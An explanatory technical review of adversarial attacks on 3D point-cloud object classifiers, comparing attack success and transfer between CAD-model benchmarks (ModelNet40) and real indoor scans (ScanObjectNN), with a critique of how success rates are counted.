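# Adversarial attacks on 3D object recognition, from CAD models to real indoor scans

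## Point clouds, attacks on them, and four meanings of transfer

An adversarial attack on 3D object recognition makes small changes to an object's shape data so that a neural network mislabels an object it had labelled correctly. The data are usually a point cloud, a set of 3D coordinates that represents the object's surface. Depth cameras and laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and the software in robots and self-driving cars has to identify the objects in them. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) introduced the first attacks designed for networks that take the points themselves as input. These attacks could make a network classify a chair or a bottle as any class the attacker chose.

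They worked on ModelNet40, as did most later researchers. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 CAD models (objects drawn in software) in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. A CAD model is complete and free of noise, with nothing around it. A scan of a real chair has holes where the camera could not reach, jitter in every coordinate, and often a piece of floor or wall attached. ScanObjectNN, a dataset of objects cut out of real indoor scans, has all of these faults. Whether attacks designed on CAD models still work on scans is more than one question, because researchers use the word "transfer" for several different experiments, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

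### From a surface to a label

A point cloud P of n points is a table with n rows, each containing the x, y and z coordinates of one point. The order of the rows carries no meaning. Most experiments use 1,024 points. Xiang and colleagues sampled that many uniformly from the surface of each CAD model, then rescaled the object to fit a ball of radius 1. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Liu and Hu, 2021) uses the same rescaling. It makes a bottle and a bed equally large, so every displacement is measured relative to the object's size. If a chair fits a ball with a radius of 50 cm, a displacement of 0.1 is 5 cm on the real chair.

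PointNet, the network that most attacks start from, classifies such a table in three steps. First, a small network turns each point separately into a long list of numbers called features. For each feature, PointNet then keeps only the largest value across all points. Finally, a second network converts these maxima into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, so reordering the rows does not change the label. Only the points that supply at least one maximum affect the label. Xiang and colleagues used these "critical points" as the initial positions for the new points that their attack adds to an object.

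PointNet does not use neighbourhoods of points. Its successor, PointNet++, groups nearby points at one or more scales. DGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, computes features along the links, and rebuilds the graph from layer to layer. It then takes a maximum, as PointNet does. Recent comparisons, such as the one in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), include two newer designs, PCT and PointMamba. PCT is a transformer, in which attention lets each point's features draw on those of the other points. PointMamba is a state-space model that processes the points as a sequence.

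### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker needs one network whose internal gradients are available. That network is the source model (many papers call it the victim or the surrogate). The network that the altered point cloud is meant to fool is the target model, and when the two are the same the attack is a white-box attack. Tang and colleagues write the standard problem as follows:

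minimise over δ: L_mis(f, P + δ, y) + λ · L_per(P, P + δ), subject to D(P, P + δ) ≤ ε

Here δ holds the displacement of every point, which for 1,024 points means 3,072 numbers. L_mis is the misclassification loss, which falls as the source model f's prediction moves away from the correct label y. L_per penalizes distortion, and λ sets its weight. The last condition is the perturbation budget, which limits each displacement to at most ε. The attacker computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to δ, takes a small step to reduce the expression, trims any displacement that exceeds ε, and repeats, typically a few hundred times. A targeted attack, which has to produce a particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label.

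Not every attack used both the penalty and the budget. In their original experiments, Xiang and colleagues used only the penalty, searching for a suitable λ in ten steps and keeping the smallest distortion that still fooled PointNet. The hard budget became customary with *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019), which imposed it on every attack to compare them fairly. The budget applied to each coordinate separately, so at ε = 0.18 a point that moves along all three axes can end up 0.31 from its original position.

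Most later papers report results at two budgets from that work, 0.18 and 0.45. Hamdi and colleagues chose 0.18 because their attack on DGCNN reached its maximum success there. They chose 0.45 arbitrarily, as a value about midway between 0.18 and 0.75, the largest budget they tested. Neither number is based on a test of what a person would notice, and 0.45 is nearly half the object's radius.

For the penalty L_per, most attacks use one of two distances, or a weighted sum of both. Each starts by finding, for every altered point, the nearest original point, and squaring the distance between them. The Chamfer distance is the average of these squares and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of them:

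Chamfer(P′, P) = (1/n) · Σ over p′ in P′ of min over p in P of ‖p′ − p‖²

Hausdorff(P′, P) = max over p′ in P′ of min over p in P of ‖p′ − p‖²

An example object has three points, A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 0) and C = (0, 1, 0). If an attack leaves A in place, lifts B by 0.1 and lifts C by 0.3, the squared distances are 0, 0.01 and 0.09. The Chamfer distance is their mean, 0.033, and the Hausdorff distance is their maximum, 0.09. If the attack instead lifts all three points by about 0.18, both distances are 0.033. A Chamfer penalty therefore allows a few stray points as long as the rest stay in place, while a Hausdorff penalty depends only on the point that moves farthest.

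Both formulas measure distances only from the altered points to the original ones. If C moves onto A, both distances are zero, although the triangle has lost a corner. Xiang and colleagues left out the reverse direction because they used these distances for attacks that add points and leave the original object intact. Liu and Hu applied the one-sided form to attacks that move points, where that reason no longer holds. A budget on displacements partly fixes this because it measures how far each point moves, so moving C by 1 exceeds a limit of 0.18.

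### The six attacks that serve as baselines

The same few methods appear repeatedly in later comparisons. 3D-Adv (Xiang and colleagues) shifts existing points or adds new ones, either singly or as small clusters and miniature aeroplanes. KNN (Tsai, Yang and colleagues, *Robust Adversarial Objects against Deep Learning Models*, 2020) penalises the distance between each point and its nearest neighbours, which keeps the surface smooth enough to manufacture. AdvPC (Hamdi and colleagues) passes the altered cloud through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape into a short code and rebuilds it, and searches for an alteration that fools the source model both before and after the rebuilding. AOF (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, 2022) splits a cloud into its smooth overall form and its fine detail, and mainly alters the smooth form.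 PF-Attack (He, Liu and colleagues, *Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization*) randomly splits the alteration into two parts at every step and optimises each part to fool the source model without the other. ShapeAdv (Lee and colleagues) adds noise to an autoencoder's code instead of to the points, then decodes the result into a shape that, according to *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds* (2020), resembles the original.

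*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) points out that two clouds with similar codes can still lie far apart in space, so one variant of ShapeAdv adds a penalty on the Chamfer distance between them.

AdvPC, AOF and PF-Attack all try to fix the same weakness. An attack that follows one network's gradients tends to exploit quirks that other networks do not share. Liu and colleagues suspected that these quirks lie mostly in the fine detail of a shape, and they tested how much of that detail the classifiers need. With only 100 of 1,024 frequency components left, PointNet still labelled 96.5% of the ModelNet40 training objects correctly, and DGCNN 88.5%. He and colleagues reasoned that an altered object that has only just crossed the source model's class boundary may still be on the correct side of another model's. They took 250 successful alterations of PointNet's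 input at ε = 0.18 and split each randomly in two. About 84% of the parts fooled PointNet on their own, which suggested to them that the parts also carry usable information about where the boundary runs.

### Success rates and the ModelNet40 record

All of these papers report the attack success rate, the share of altered point clouds that the target model gets wrong. Hamdi and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, divide by all the objects they attacked, while Liu and colleagues divide only by the objects that the target model classified correctly before the attack.

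Counting objects that the target model already mislabelled inflates an attack's success rate, especially when the classifier is weak. Suppose the attacker alters 100 objects, 90 of which the model had labelled correctly. The attack turns 5 correct labels into wrong ones, and the 10 existing errors remain. The success rate is 15% if all objects are counted, but 5.6% if only the 90 that were correct beforehand are counted. If the data were noisier and the model had been right on only 70 objects, the same 5 new errors would give 35% by the first count and 7.1% by the second. An attack that did nothing would then score 30% by the first count and zero by the second.

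If a classifier has accuracy a on unaltered objects, and an attack succeeds on a share s of the objects that the classifier had labelled correctly, the all-objects rate is about (1 − a) + a · s. Liu and colleagues published both rates for the same attacks, so readers can check the formula. For 3D-Adv, with PointNet as source model and PointNet++ as target model, s was 5.01% and PointNet++ had a clean accuracy of 90.7%, which gives an all-objects rate of 13.8%. The reported figure is 12.8%, a little lower because the alteration also pushed some wrongly labelled objects back into the right class. Their own attack, AOF, scored 57.2% on the same pair among objects labelled correctly beforehand and 60.7% among all objects. AOF is therefore more than eleven times as successful as 3D-Adv by the first measure and less than five times by the second. Liu and Hu avoided the problem by attacking only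 objects that the classifiers had labelled well to begin with.

In an early study, Xiang and colleagues took 25 test objects from each of ten classes and altered their point clouds to make PointNet assign each object to each of the nine other classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The researchers then gave the altered clouds to other networks and counted any wrong label as a success. The clouds with shifted points fooled PointNet++ in 3.9% of cases and DGCNN in 1.9%. They fooled even a second PointNet, identical in design but trained from a different random start, in only 5.5% of cases, because the attack had been fitted to the first network's weights.

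Hamdi and colleagues designed AdvPC to transfer better between networks, and they partly succeeded. In a test on 250 objects, with PointNet as source model and ε = 0.18, DGCNN mislabelled 22.4% of the objects altered by AdvPC, against 6.8% for 3D-Adv and 6.0% for KNN. DGCNN already mislabelled 6.3% of unaltered objects, so the two older attacks had almost no effect. AdvPC transferred best from DGCNN to the single-scale PointNet++, at 64.4%. Raising ε from 0.18 to 0.45 made surprisingly little difference for most pairs. PF-Attack later reached 61.5% from PointNet to the single-scale PointNet++, compared with 27.6% for AdvPC, but it did worse from the multi-scale PointNet++ to DGCNN, with 24.3% against AdvPC's 39.6%.

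The table gives figures for ModelNet40 at ε = 0.18, with PointNet as the source model and DGCNN as the target model. All rates are percentages.

| Measured by | Objects attacked | Objects counted | 3D-Adv | KNN | AdvPC | AOF | PF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdi and colleagues | 250 | all | 6.8 | 6.0 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,468 | all | 12.2 | 17.4 | 20.8 | 32.7 | – |
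| Liu and colleagues | 2,468 | correct beforehand | 4.2 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 29.4 | – |
| He and colleagues | 250 | all | – | – | – | – | 24.8 |

KNN scores 6.0% in one laboratory and 17.4% in another, counted the same way. The choice of objects and the particular DGCNN each group trained may both have contributed, so a ten-point difference between two papers is weak evidence that one attack beats another. The two ways of counting also get mixed. The 2026 comparison by Tang and colleagues defines the rate over all altered clouds, but its entries for this pair, 29.4% for AOF and 24.8% for PF-Attack, are exactly the figures in the original papers, which counted in different ways. If both attacks were counted the same way, AOF's lead would probably be larger.

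### Four questions under one word

Every entry in that table concerns cross-architecture transfer, which is an attack's success against a target model that has a different architecture from the source model but was trained on the same dataset. Three other experiments are also called transfer or mistaken for it.

| Question | Objects the attacker alters | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|
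| Does the method work when rerun on scans? | scans | trained on scans | the same model, or another one trained on scans |
| Cross-architecture transfer | CAD models or scans | trained on the same dataset as the target model | of another design |
| Cross-dataset transfer | objects of a class that both datasets contain | trained on CAD models | trained on scans |
| Physical transfer | a shape that the attacker then manufactures and scans | any | the same model or another, applied to the new scan |

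Rerunning a method on scans is the easiest of these kinds of transfer for the attacker, who has the scans and the gradients of a model trained on them. Only the loss, the penalty weights and the budget come from the CAD experiments. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) contains an early benchmark of this kind and claims consistent performance on synthetic and real-world clouds. A high success rate in this test shows that the method does not depend on clean surfaces, but it does not show whether a cloud built with a CAD-trained model would fool any model trained on scans.

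Cross-architecture transfer matters because an outside attacker rarely has a deployed model's weights but can train a substitute if the same training data are available. Tang and colleagues build part of this assumption into their formal statement, which requires the target model to have the same classes as the source model. Most published results concern either cross-architecture transfer or the rerun on scans, and some combine the two by building adversarial clouds on one scan-trained model and testing them on another.

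In cross-dataset transfer, the attacker's network and the target classifier are trained on different datasets. The attacker has a public library of CAD models and a network trained on it, while the robot's classifier was trained on scans. The experiment needs a class that appears in both datasets, and a control that measures the classifier's error rate on unaltered CAD models. A scan-trained classifier may mislabel an ordinary CAD chair because its training data contained no chairs that clean. If it mislabels 40 of 100 unaltered chairs and 45 of 100 altered ones, a 45% attack success rate over all objects mostly reflects the mismatch between the datasets.

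Physical transfer means that an attack still succeeds after the altered object is manufactured and scanned. The scanner samples a new set of points from the object's surface, with its own noise and gaps, so only a change in the surface's shape can carry over. Xiang and colleagues conceded in a footnote that it was still unclear how anyone would create their added loose points in the real world. Tsai and colleagues designed the KNN attack with manufacture in mind. But a test of a printed object does not always involve a scan-trained network. If the target model is the same CAD-trained network that served as the source model, the experiment tests whether the alteration survives printing and scanning, but not cross-dataset transfer.

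## The ScanObjectNN benchmark: CAD-trained classifiers tested on scans

Classifiers mislabel some scans even without an attack, and how many they mislabel depends heavily on their training data. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*. At the time, the best networks scored about 92% on ModelNet40, less than one percentage point apart. Uy and colleagues built ScanObjectNN to test whether networks with such scores would also recognise real objects.

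### From scanned rooms to single objects

The objects in ScanObjectNN come from SceneNN (100 scenes) and ScanNet (1,513 scenes), two collections of indoor scenes reconstructed from depth-camera recordings. The researchers chose 700 of these scenes, checked each object by hand, corrected inconsistent labels, and discarded objects that were ambiguous, too sparse or badly reconstructed. They also dropped classes with too few examples to train on. This left 2,902 objects in 15 classes, ranging from 78 bags to 395 chairs. ModelNet40 has more than four times as many objects. Because the worst reconstructions were removed, ScanObjectNN is probably somewhat easier than scans from a robot's camera.

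The objects come in several variants. OBJ_ONLY contains only the points assigned to the object in the scene annotations, so it is the closest counterpart to a CAD model. The scanned surfaces still have noise, holes and uneven point density. OBJ_BG contains every point inside a tight box around the object, including pieces of floor, wall or neighbouring furniture.

A detection system in a real room often misjudges where the box around an object should go. The PB variants (for "perturbed") imitate this by moving the box at random before cutting out its contents. In their names, T25 and T50 stand for a shift of up to 25% or 50% of the box's size along each axis, R for a rotation about the vertical axis, and S for a change of scale. A chair in PB_T50_RS, the hardest variant, may lack its legs and include part of a desk. Uy and colleagues drew five random boxes per object and discarded any point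 cloud that kept less than half of the object's points.

ScanObjectNN's perturbed variants crop each of 2,902 objects with five boxes, giving at most 14,510 clouds, which is why many papers describe it as a set of 15,000 objects. Tang and colleagues list 11,416 training clouds and 2,882 test clouds, 14,298 in total, so they must have used one of these variants. If a fifth of the objects are in the test set, as in Uy and colleagues' split, the 2,882 test clouds come from only about 580 objects. An attack that works on one crop of a chair will probably work on some of the other four, so a success rate over these clouds is less precise than it would be if each showed a different object.

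### Trained on CAD models, tested on scans

For their main test, Uy and colleagues trained six networks on ModelNet40 and gave them scans from the eleven classes that both datasets contain: bed, cabinet, chair, desk, display, door, shelf, sink, sofa, table and toilet. They removed the background from every scan, because CAD models have none. No network reached 50% accuracy on any variant. DGCNN, which had scored 92.2% on ModelNet40, came closest.

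The table gives DGCNN's accuracy in per cent. For the last column, the network was trained and tested on the same variant, using all 15 classes. The scans used for that column included background, except in OBJ_ONLY.

| Variant | How the points are selected | Trained on ModelNet40, background removed | Trained on scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ_ONLY | the object's own points | 49.3 | 86.2 |
| OBJ_BG | everything in a tight box | – | 82.8 |
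| PB_T25 | box shifted by up to 25% | 42.4 | 83.3 |
| PB_T25_R | box also rotated | 40.3 | 81.5 |
| PB_T50_R | box shifted by up to 50% and rotated | 36.6 | 80.0 |
| PB_T50_RS | box also rescaled | 36.8 | 78.1 |

Most of the loss in accuracy occurs before any bounding box is moved. OBJ_ONLY has no background and no badly placed boxes, yet DGCNN falls from 92.2% to 49.3% on it. Uy and colleagues attribute this to the scanned shapes, which have missing parts, low-frequency surface noise and inexact edges. The change from 40 classes to eleven may also contribute, since some classes are harder than others. The further drop to 36.8% comes from misplaced boxes, which can do little except cut pieces off the object when there is no background.

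Training on scans recovers most of this accuracy. Uy and colleagues trained on 80% of the objects and tested on the other 20%. They kept objects from the same scene on the same side of the split, so that a network could not gain accuracy by recognising a chair that matched one it had trained on. DGCNN then reached 78.1% on PB_T50_RS with background and 81.5% without. The 81.5% is the fairer comparison with the 36.8% from CAD training, because neither includes background. The same network therefore scored almost 45 points higher when trained on scans instead of CAD models.

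Accuracy on ModelNet40 was a poor predictor of accuracy on scans. PointCNN, which extends the convolutions of image networks to points, had the highest accuracy of the six networks on CAD models, at 92.5%. After the same training, its accuracy on OBJ_ONLY was 32.2%, ten percentage points lower than PointNet's, although PointNet was the oldest and simplest point-based network in the comparison.

### The reverse test

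Uy and colleagues also trained the networks on PB_T50_RS and tested them on ModelNet40. This direction matters for cross-dataset transfer, in which a scan-trained classifier is tested on an altered CAD model. The next table compares both directions, with background removed from all scans. All figures are percentages. SpiderCNN is another convolutional design, and 3DmFV summarises the points statistically before a network classifies them.

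| Network | CAD to CAD | CAD to OBJ_ONLY | CAD to PB_T50_RS | PB_T50_RS to PB_T50_RS | PB_T50_RS to CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DmFV | 91.4 | 30.9 | 24.9 | 69.8 | 54.1 |
| PointNet | 89.2 | 42.3 | 31.1 | 74.4 | 60.4 |
| SpiderCNN | 90.0 | 44.2 | 30.9 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| PointNet++ | 90.7 | 43.6 | 32.0 | 80.2 | 55.0 |
| DGCNN | 92.2 | 49.3 | 36.8 | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| PointCNN | 92.5 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 80.8 | 38.1 |

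All six networks do better when trained on scans and tested on CAD models than the other way round. Uy and colleagues conclude that real data make better training material because they are more varied. Part of the difference comes from the choice of test set. The CAD-trained networks were tested on badly cropped scans, while the scan-trained networks were tested on complete, clean objects. If the CAD-trained networks are tested on OBJ_ONLY instead, the gap between the two directions shrinks from 22 points to 9 for DGCNN and from 14 to 6 for PointCNN.

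Leaving the background in during training lowers most of the reverse scores. DGCNN drops to 54.7% and PointNet to 50.9%, although PointCNN improves to 49.2%. Uy and colleagues also tried networks that label each point as object or background while classifying the whole cloud. The DGCNN version scored 56.5% on ModelNet40 and 79.7% on PB_T50_RS, less than two points above the standard DGCNN on each.

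Accuracy varied widely between the classes that make up these averages. The DGCNN trained with background labelled every CAD table correctly, 94% of displays and 85% of doors, but only 12% of toilets, 11.6% of desks and 9% of beds. Uy and colleagues point out that beds, desks and cabinets usually stand against a wall or in a corner, so a camera never captures them whole, and a complete bed is an unfamiliar shape to a classifier trained on scans. The perfect score for tables calls for some caution, since a classifier that labelled every desk a table would also get all the tables right.

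### Accuracy since 2019

The 2019 figures for scan-trained networks are well out of date. In *Let Images Give You More*, Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2022) reached 86.7% on ScanObjectNN by using pictures of the objects during training. On PB_T50_RS, *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction based on cross-stage structure* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.3% for a network with only 2.5 million parameters, and *Graph Smoothing for Enhanced Local Geometry Learning in Point Cloud Analysis* (2026) reports 88.1%.

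Transformers pre-trained on other data to learn general shape features can score higher. *Position Anchor Tuning* (2026) reports scores between 83.1% and 90.0% for four of them after full training on PB_T50_RS, against roughly 93% for all four on ModelNet40. The highest published score appears to be 96.18%, which Liang, Feng and colleagues report in the abstract of *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Spectral Domain for Point Cloud Learning* (2024). They added a small trainable module to PointGPT-L, a large pre-trained model. In *PointGPT* (2023), that model had scored 93.4% after an extra round of training on a mixture of datasets, and a smaller version without the extra round had scored 86.9%.

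Some of the apparent progress may come from how researchers choose which accuracy to report. Uy and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving and reported its accuracy at that point. But *Pointy* (2026) reports the best test accuracy each method reached during training, so chance fluctuations tend to raise the figure.

All these models trained on scans from the benchmark, and models trained without them still classify scans poorly. *Pointy* also lists results for zero-shot classifiers, which assign an object to the class whose text description fits it best and need no training examples from the benchmark. One of them, a transformer pre-trained on more than a million point clouds, labels 85.4% of ModelNet40 objects correctly but only 51.1% of ScanObjectNN objects. That second figure is close to DGCNN's 49.3% from 2019 partly by coincidence, because the classes and methods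 differ. But a much larger supply of training shapes has evidently not closed the gap between CAD models and scans.

### What low accuracy does to a success rate

The CAD-trained DGCNN mislabels 63.2% of the scans in PB_T50_RS without any attack. If an attack's success rate counts every wrong label, a reported 60% would be lower than the model's error rate on unmodified scans.

A hypothetical attack fools a classifier on 10% of the objects it would otherwise label correctly and leaves its existing errors in place. If success is measured as the share of all objects misclassified, the attack scores 17% against the CAD-trained DGCNN on ModelNet40, 56% on OBJ_ONLY and 67% on PB_T50_RS. It scores 30% against a DGCNN trained on PB_T50_RS, and 19% against a modern classifier with 90% accuracy on that variant. The attack is equally effective in all five cases, but a reader who saw only the 17% and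 67% figures would conclude that it works four times better on scans.

Published attacks on scans generally target classifiers trained on scans, so the distortion is smaller than in the worst of these cases, but it remains. Many of these classifiers are still the older networks. In Uy and colleagues' tests on PB_T50_RS with background, PointNet misclassified 31.8% of objects, PointNet++ 22.1% and DGCNN 21.9%.

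Clean accuracy can also help show whether a paper's attack success rate includes objects that the target model misclassified before the attack. Tang and colleagues define the rate over all altered clouds. When they build 3D-Adv clouds from scans with PointNet as the source model, the success rate at ε = 0.18 is only 9.0% against DGCNN and 1.2% against PointMamba. If existing errors counted, PointMamba would have to label nearly 99% of the scans correctly, which seems to be higher than any published accuracy on PB_T50_RS. They presumably left out the objects that the target had already mislabelled, at least in this part of the comparison.

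### No direct test of cross-dataset transfer

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study of whether adversarial attacks transfer from a CAD-trained model to a scan-trained one. A few experiments come close. *Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising* (2024) attacks zero-shot classifiers on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, but its attacks use the target model's own gradients, so they do not test transfer between models.

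*Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that deletes 100 points. It fits a linear formula on a source classifier to predict which points matter most, then applies the formula to objects meant for a different target classifier. An attacker could in principle fit the formula on CAD models and use it on scans, but the reported transfer results are between networks on the ModelNet40 test set. *NoPain* (2025) uses no source classifier and sends no queries to the target. Such an attack would suit a cross-dataset test because there is no source classifier whose classes have to match the target's.

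For ordinary gradient attacks, mismatched class lists are the most obvious obstacle. Even some of the eleven shared classes have different names in the two datasets, such as "monitor" and "display". Xiang and colleagues attacked objects from ten classes, but aeroplanes, bottles and vases have no counterpart among the scans, so only 1,050 of their 2,250 combinations of object and wrong label would remain. Untargeted attacks are also affected, because the easiest way to fool a CAD-trained model may be to make it label a chair as a "stool", a class that the scan-trained model does not have. Researchers could avoid this by retraining both models on the eleven shared classes, which takes some computing time but needs no new data.

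A difference in normalisation is harder to notice and could cause larger errors. Most attack papers, including *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024), scale each object to fit a ball of radius 1. Uy and colleagues write only that their ModelNet40 coordinates lie between −1 and 1, which could mean either that ball or a cube with sides of length 2. A cube-shaped object that just fits the ball measures 0.58 from its centre to each face, so a displacement of 0.18 covers 31% of that distance. If the same object is scaled to fill the larger cube, the distance is 1 and the displacement covers 18% of it.

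Background and cropping change the scale again. If a chair fits in a ball with a radius of 50 cm, a budget of 0.18 allows a shift of 9 cm. An attached strip of wall may increase the radius to 80 cm, and the same budget then allows 14.4 cm. A chair missing its legs is enlarged until it fills the ball. A model trained on scans has therefore learned chairs at many relative sizes, while the attacker's CAD chair is always complete and fills the ball. An experimenter would have to apply the same scaling rule to both datasets and state the budget relative to the object alone.

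Low clean accuracy is harder to work around. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* tests only ModelNet40 objects that the classifiers under attack already label well, 25 from each of ten classes. A cross-dataset study could apply the same filter, keeping only CAD models that both the source and target classifiers label correctly. Many tables and displays would pass, but with Uy and colleagues' DGCNN as the target, at most 9% of beds would remain.

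The classifier might also have scored the correct class only slightly above the runner-up for those few beds, so that almost any disturbance would change the label. To distinguish this from the effect of a real attack, the experimenter would need to move the points of the same objects at random, by the same distances, and count how many labels change.

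## The Critical Feature Guidance attack on CAD models and on scans

It is easier to run the same attack separately on CAD models and on scans, each time with classifiers trained on that kind of data, than to test it across datasets. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* with their own attack, Critical Feature Guidance (CFG), and three older ones. They built each altered point cloud on one network and tested it on others, so their results on scans combine a rerun of the method with transfer between architectures. They concluded that every attack transfers better on scans because the classifiers perform poorly there. Several of their own figures contradict the claim that every attack transfers better, and their explanation is doubtful.

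### Damaging the features that networks share

The method builds on the observation that different networks seem to rely on the same parts of an object, so damaging those parts should fool all of them. Pang and colleagues scored every point by its importance to a network's decision and coloured the 200 highest-scoring points red. On an aeroplane, the red points clustered at the nose, wings and tail for every network they examined. The supplement to *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) has similar pictures for six networks, covering seven CAD models and four scans.

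This evidence is only visual. Two networks that each picked 200 of 1,024 points at random would share about 39, and the researchers do not report how many their networks shared.

An ordinary attack lowers the score of the correct class at the network's output. It can do so through any features, including ones peculiar to the source model. CFG works on a middle layer instead. When the source model f processes a cloud, this layer produces features A₁, A₂ and so on. The attacker computes a gradient G for each feature, which measures how strongly the network's decision depends on it, and then solves this problem:

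minimise over P′: −L_cls(f, P′, y) + α · Σ over j of G_j · A_j(P′) + β · Chamfer(P′, P), subject to D(P, P′) ≤ ε

L_cls is the classification loss, which grows as f becomes less confident of the correct label y, so it carries a minus sign. The sum in the middle is the critical-feature term. If one feature has a gradient of 0.9 and another has a gradient of 0.1, reducing the first by 0.5 lowers the sum by 0.45, while reducing the second by the same amount lowers it by only 0.05, so the attack mostly reduces the first. A feature with a negative gradient lowers the correct class's score, so the attack strengthens it. This reading assumes that G is the gradient of the correct class's score, which Pang and colleagues do not state outright. The Chamfer term limits distortion. Pang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 10, and found that other values of α made little difference.

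The attack begins with a small random displacement and takes 200 steps. After each step it keeps only the part of each displacement that is perpendicular to the original surface, so points on a table top can move up or down but not sideways. It then shortens any displacement that exceeds ε. The PF-Attack of He and colleagues uses almost the same loop, so the two attacks differ mainly in their loss. CFG takes about four seconds per object, and PF-Attack six.

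With DGCNN as the source model, the altered clouds transferred best when the attack used the second of four convolutional layers. Pang and colleagues reason that the first layer has not yet learned the features that decide the class, while the later layers have become too specific to DGCNN. *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* argues on theoretical grounds that similar attacks on image classifiers have limited transfer because any number of steps is essentially equivalent to one step along the direction of feature importance. CFG weights features in a similar way, so the objection may apply to it too.

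### Results on CAD models

The ModelNet40 tests used 25 objects from each of ten classes. With PointNet as the source model and ε = 0.18, CFG fooled DGCNN on 39.3% of objects, compared with 24.8% for PF-Attack and 22.4% for AdvPC. Averaged over all twelve source-target pairs formed by PointNet, DGCNN and the two versions of PointNet++, the success rate was 53.1% for CFG and 40.2% for PF-Attack.

Almost all of this transfer comes from the critical-feature term. Without it, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 2.4% against DGCNN and from 72.6% to 11.6% against the multi-scale PointNet++. Removing the Chamfer term instead changed the rates by less than two percentage points. The Chamfer term reduces distortion, lowering the Chamfer distance from 0.40 to 0.32 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.40 to 0.36. Pang and colleagues give neither the units nor the budget for these distances. If 0.32 were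 a plain average distance on an object with a radius of 1, the points would lie almost a third of the radius from the original surface, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the two versions of the attack.

Shared critical parts do not fully explain how well the attack transfers between networks. Clouds built on PointNet fooled the multi-scale PointNet++ in 72.6% of cases, but clouds built on that PointNet++ fooled PointNet in only 17.6%. They fooled DGCNN in 25.3%, well below the 39.6% that AdvPC achieved from PointNet++ to DGCNN. Networks that rely on the same parts of an object can evidently differ greatly in how much damage to those parts they tolerate.

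PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to points, was also easy to fool. Clouds built on PointNet fooled it in 68.1% of cases, and in the supplement, those built on DGCNN did so in 70.1% and those built on the single-scale PointNet++ in 61.8%. PointConv seems to be vulnerable to clouds from several networks, whether or not they resemble it, although Pang and colleagues suggest that it and PointNet may have similar weaknesses.

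### The same attacks on scans

The next table compares the two datasets, with PointNet as the source model and ε = 0.18. All rates are percentages. GeoA3 is a white-box attack whose loss accounts for surface geometry. Among the target models, CurveNet gathers features along curves on the surface, PT (Point Transformer) is a transformer, like PCT, and Point-PN adds a few trained layers to a network with no trainable parameters.

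| Target model | 3D-Adv, CAD | 3D-Adv, scans | GeoA3, CAD | GeoA3, scans | PF-Attack, CAD | PF-Attack, scans | CFG, CAD | CFG, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ (multi-scale) | 8.4 | 7.5 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| PointNet++ (single-scale) | 10.4 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| DGCNN | 6.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 18.2 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 58.3 |
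| PointConv | 0.8 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 21.7 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 68.1 | 61.7 |
| PointCNN | 1.0 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 45.0 | 32.7 | 50.9 |
| CurveNet | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 47.1 | 29.2 | 64.5 |
| PCT | 0 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 23.4 | 45.6 | 30.4 | 63.6 |
| PT | 0.2 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 27.3 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Point-PN | 1.2 | 27.3 | 5.5 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 68.8 | 42.5 | 80.0 |

CFG gains most against Point-PN, CurveNet and PCT, with success rates 33 to 38 points higher on scans than on CAD models. Its success rate is 6 to 13 points lower on scans against PointConv and both versions of PointNet++. Each of the older attacks also does worse on scans against at least one target. Eight of the 36 comparisons in the table contradict the claim that every attack transfers better on scans.

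The supplement repeats the experiment with three more source models, which brings the total to 144 comparisons at this budget. The attack success rate is lower on scans than on CAD models in 26 of them. The largest drop, from 88.9% to 63.9%, occurs when CFG uses DGCNN as its source and the single-scale PointNet++ as its target. In all 26 cases the target is PointNet, one of the two versions of PointNet++, PointConv or PT. Against the other five targets, every attack from every source model succeeds more often on scans.

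The claim does hold for averages. Over the nine targets in the table, CFG's mean success rate is 51.2% on CAD models and 64.5% on scans, and the three older attacks also have higher means on scans. But the difference nearly disappears at the larger budget of ε = 0.45, where CFG averages 65.4% on CAD models and 66.6% on scans.

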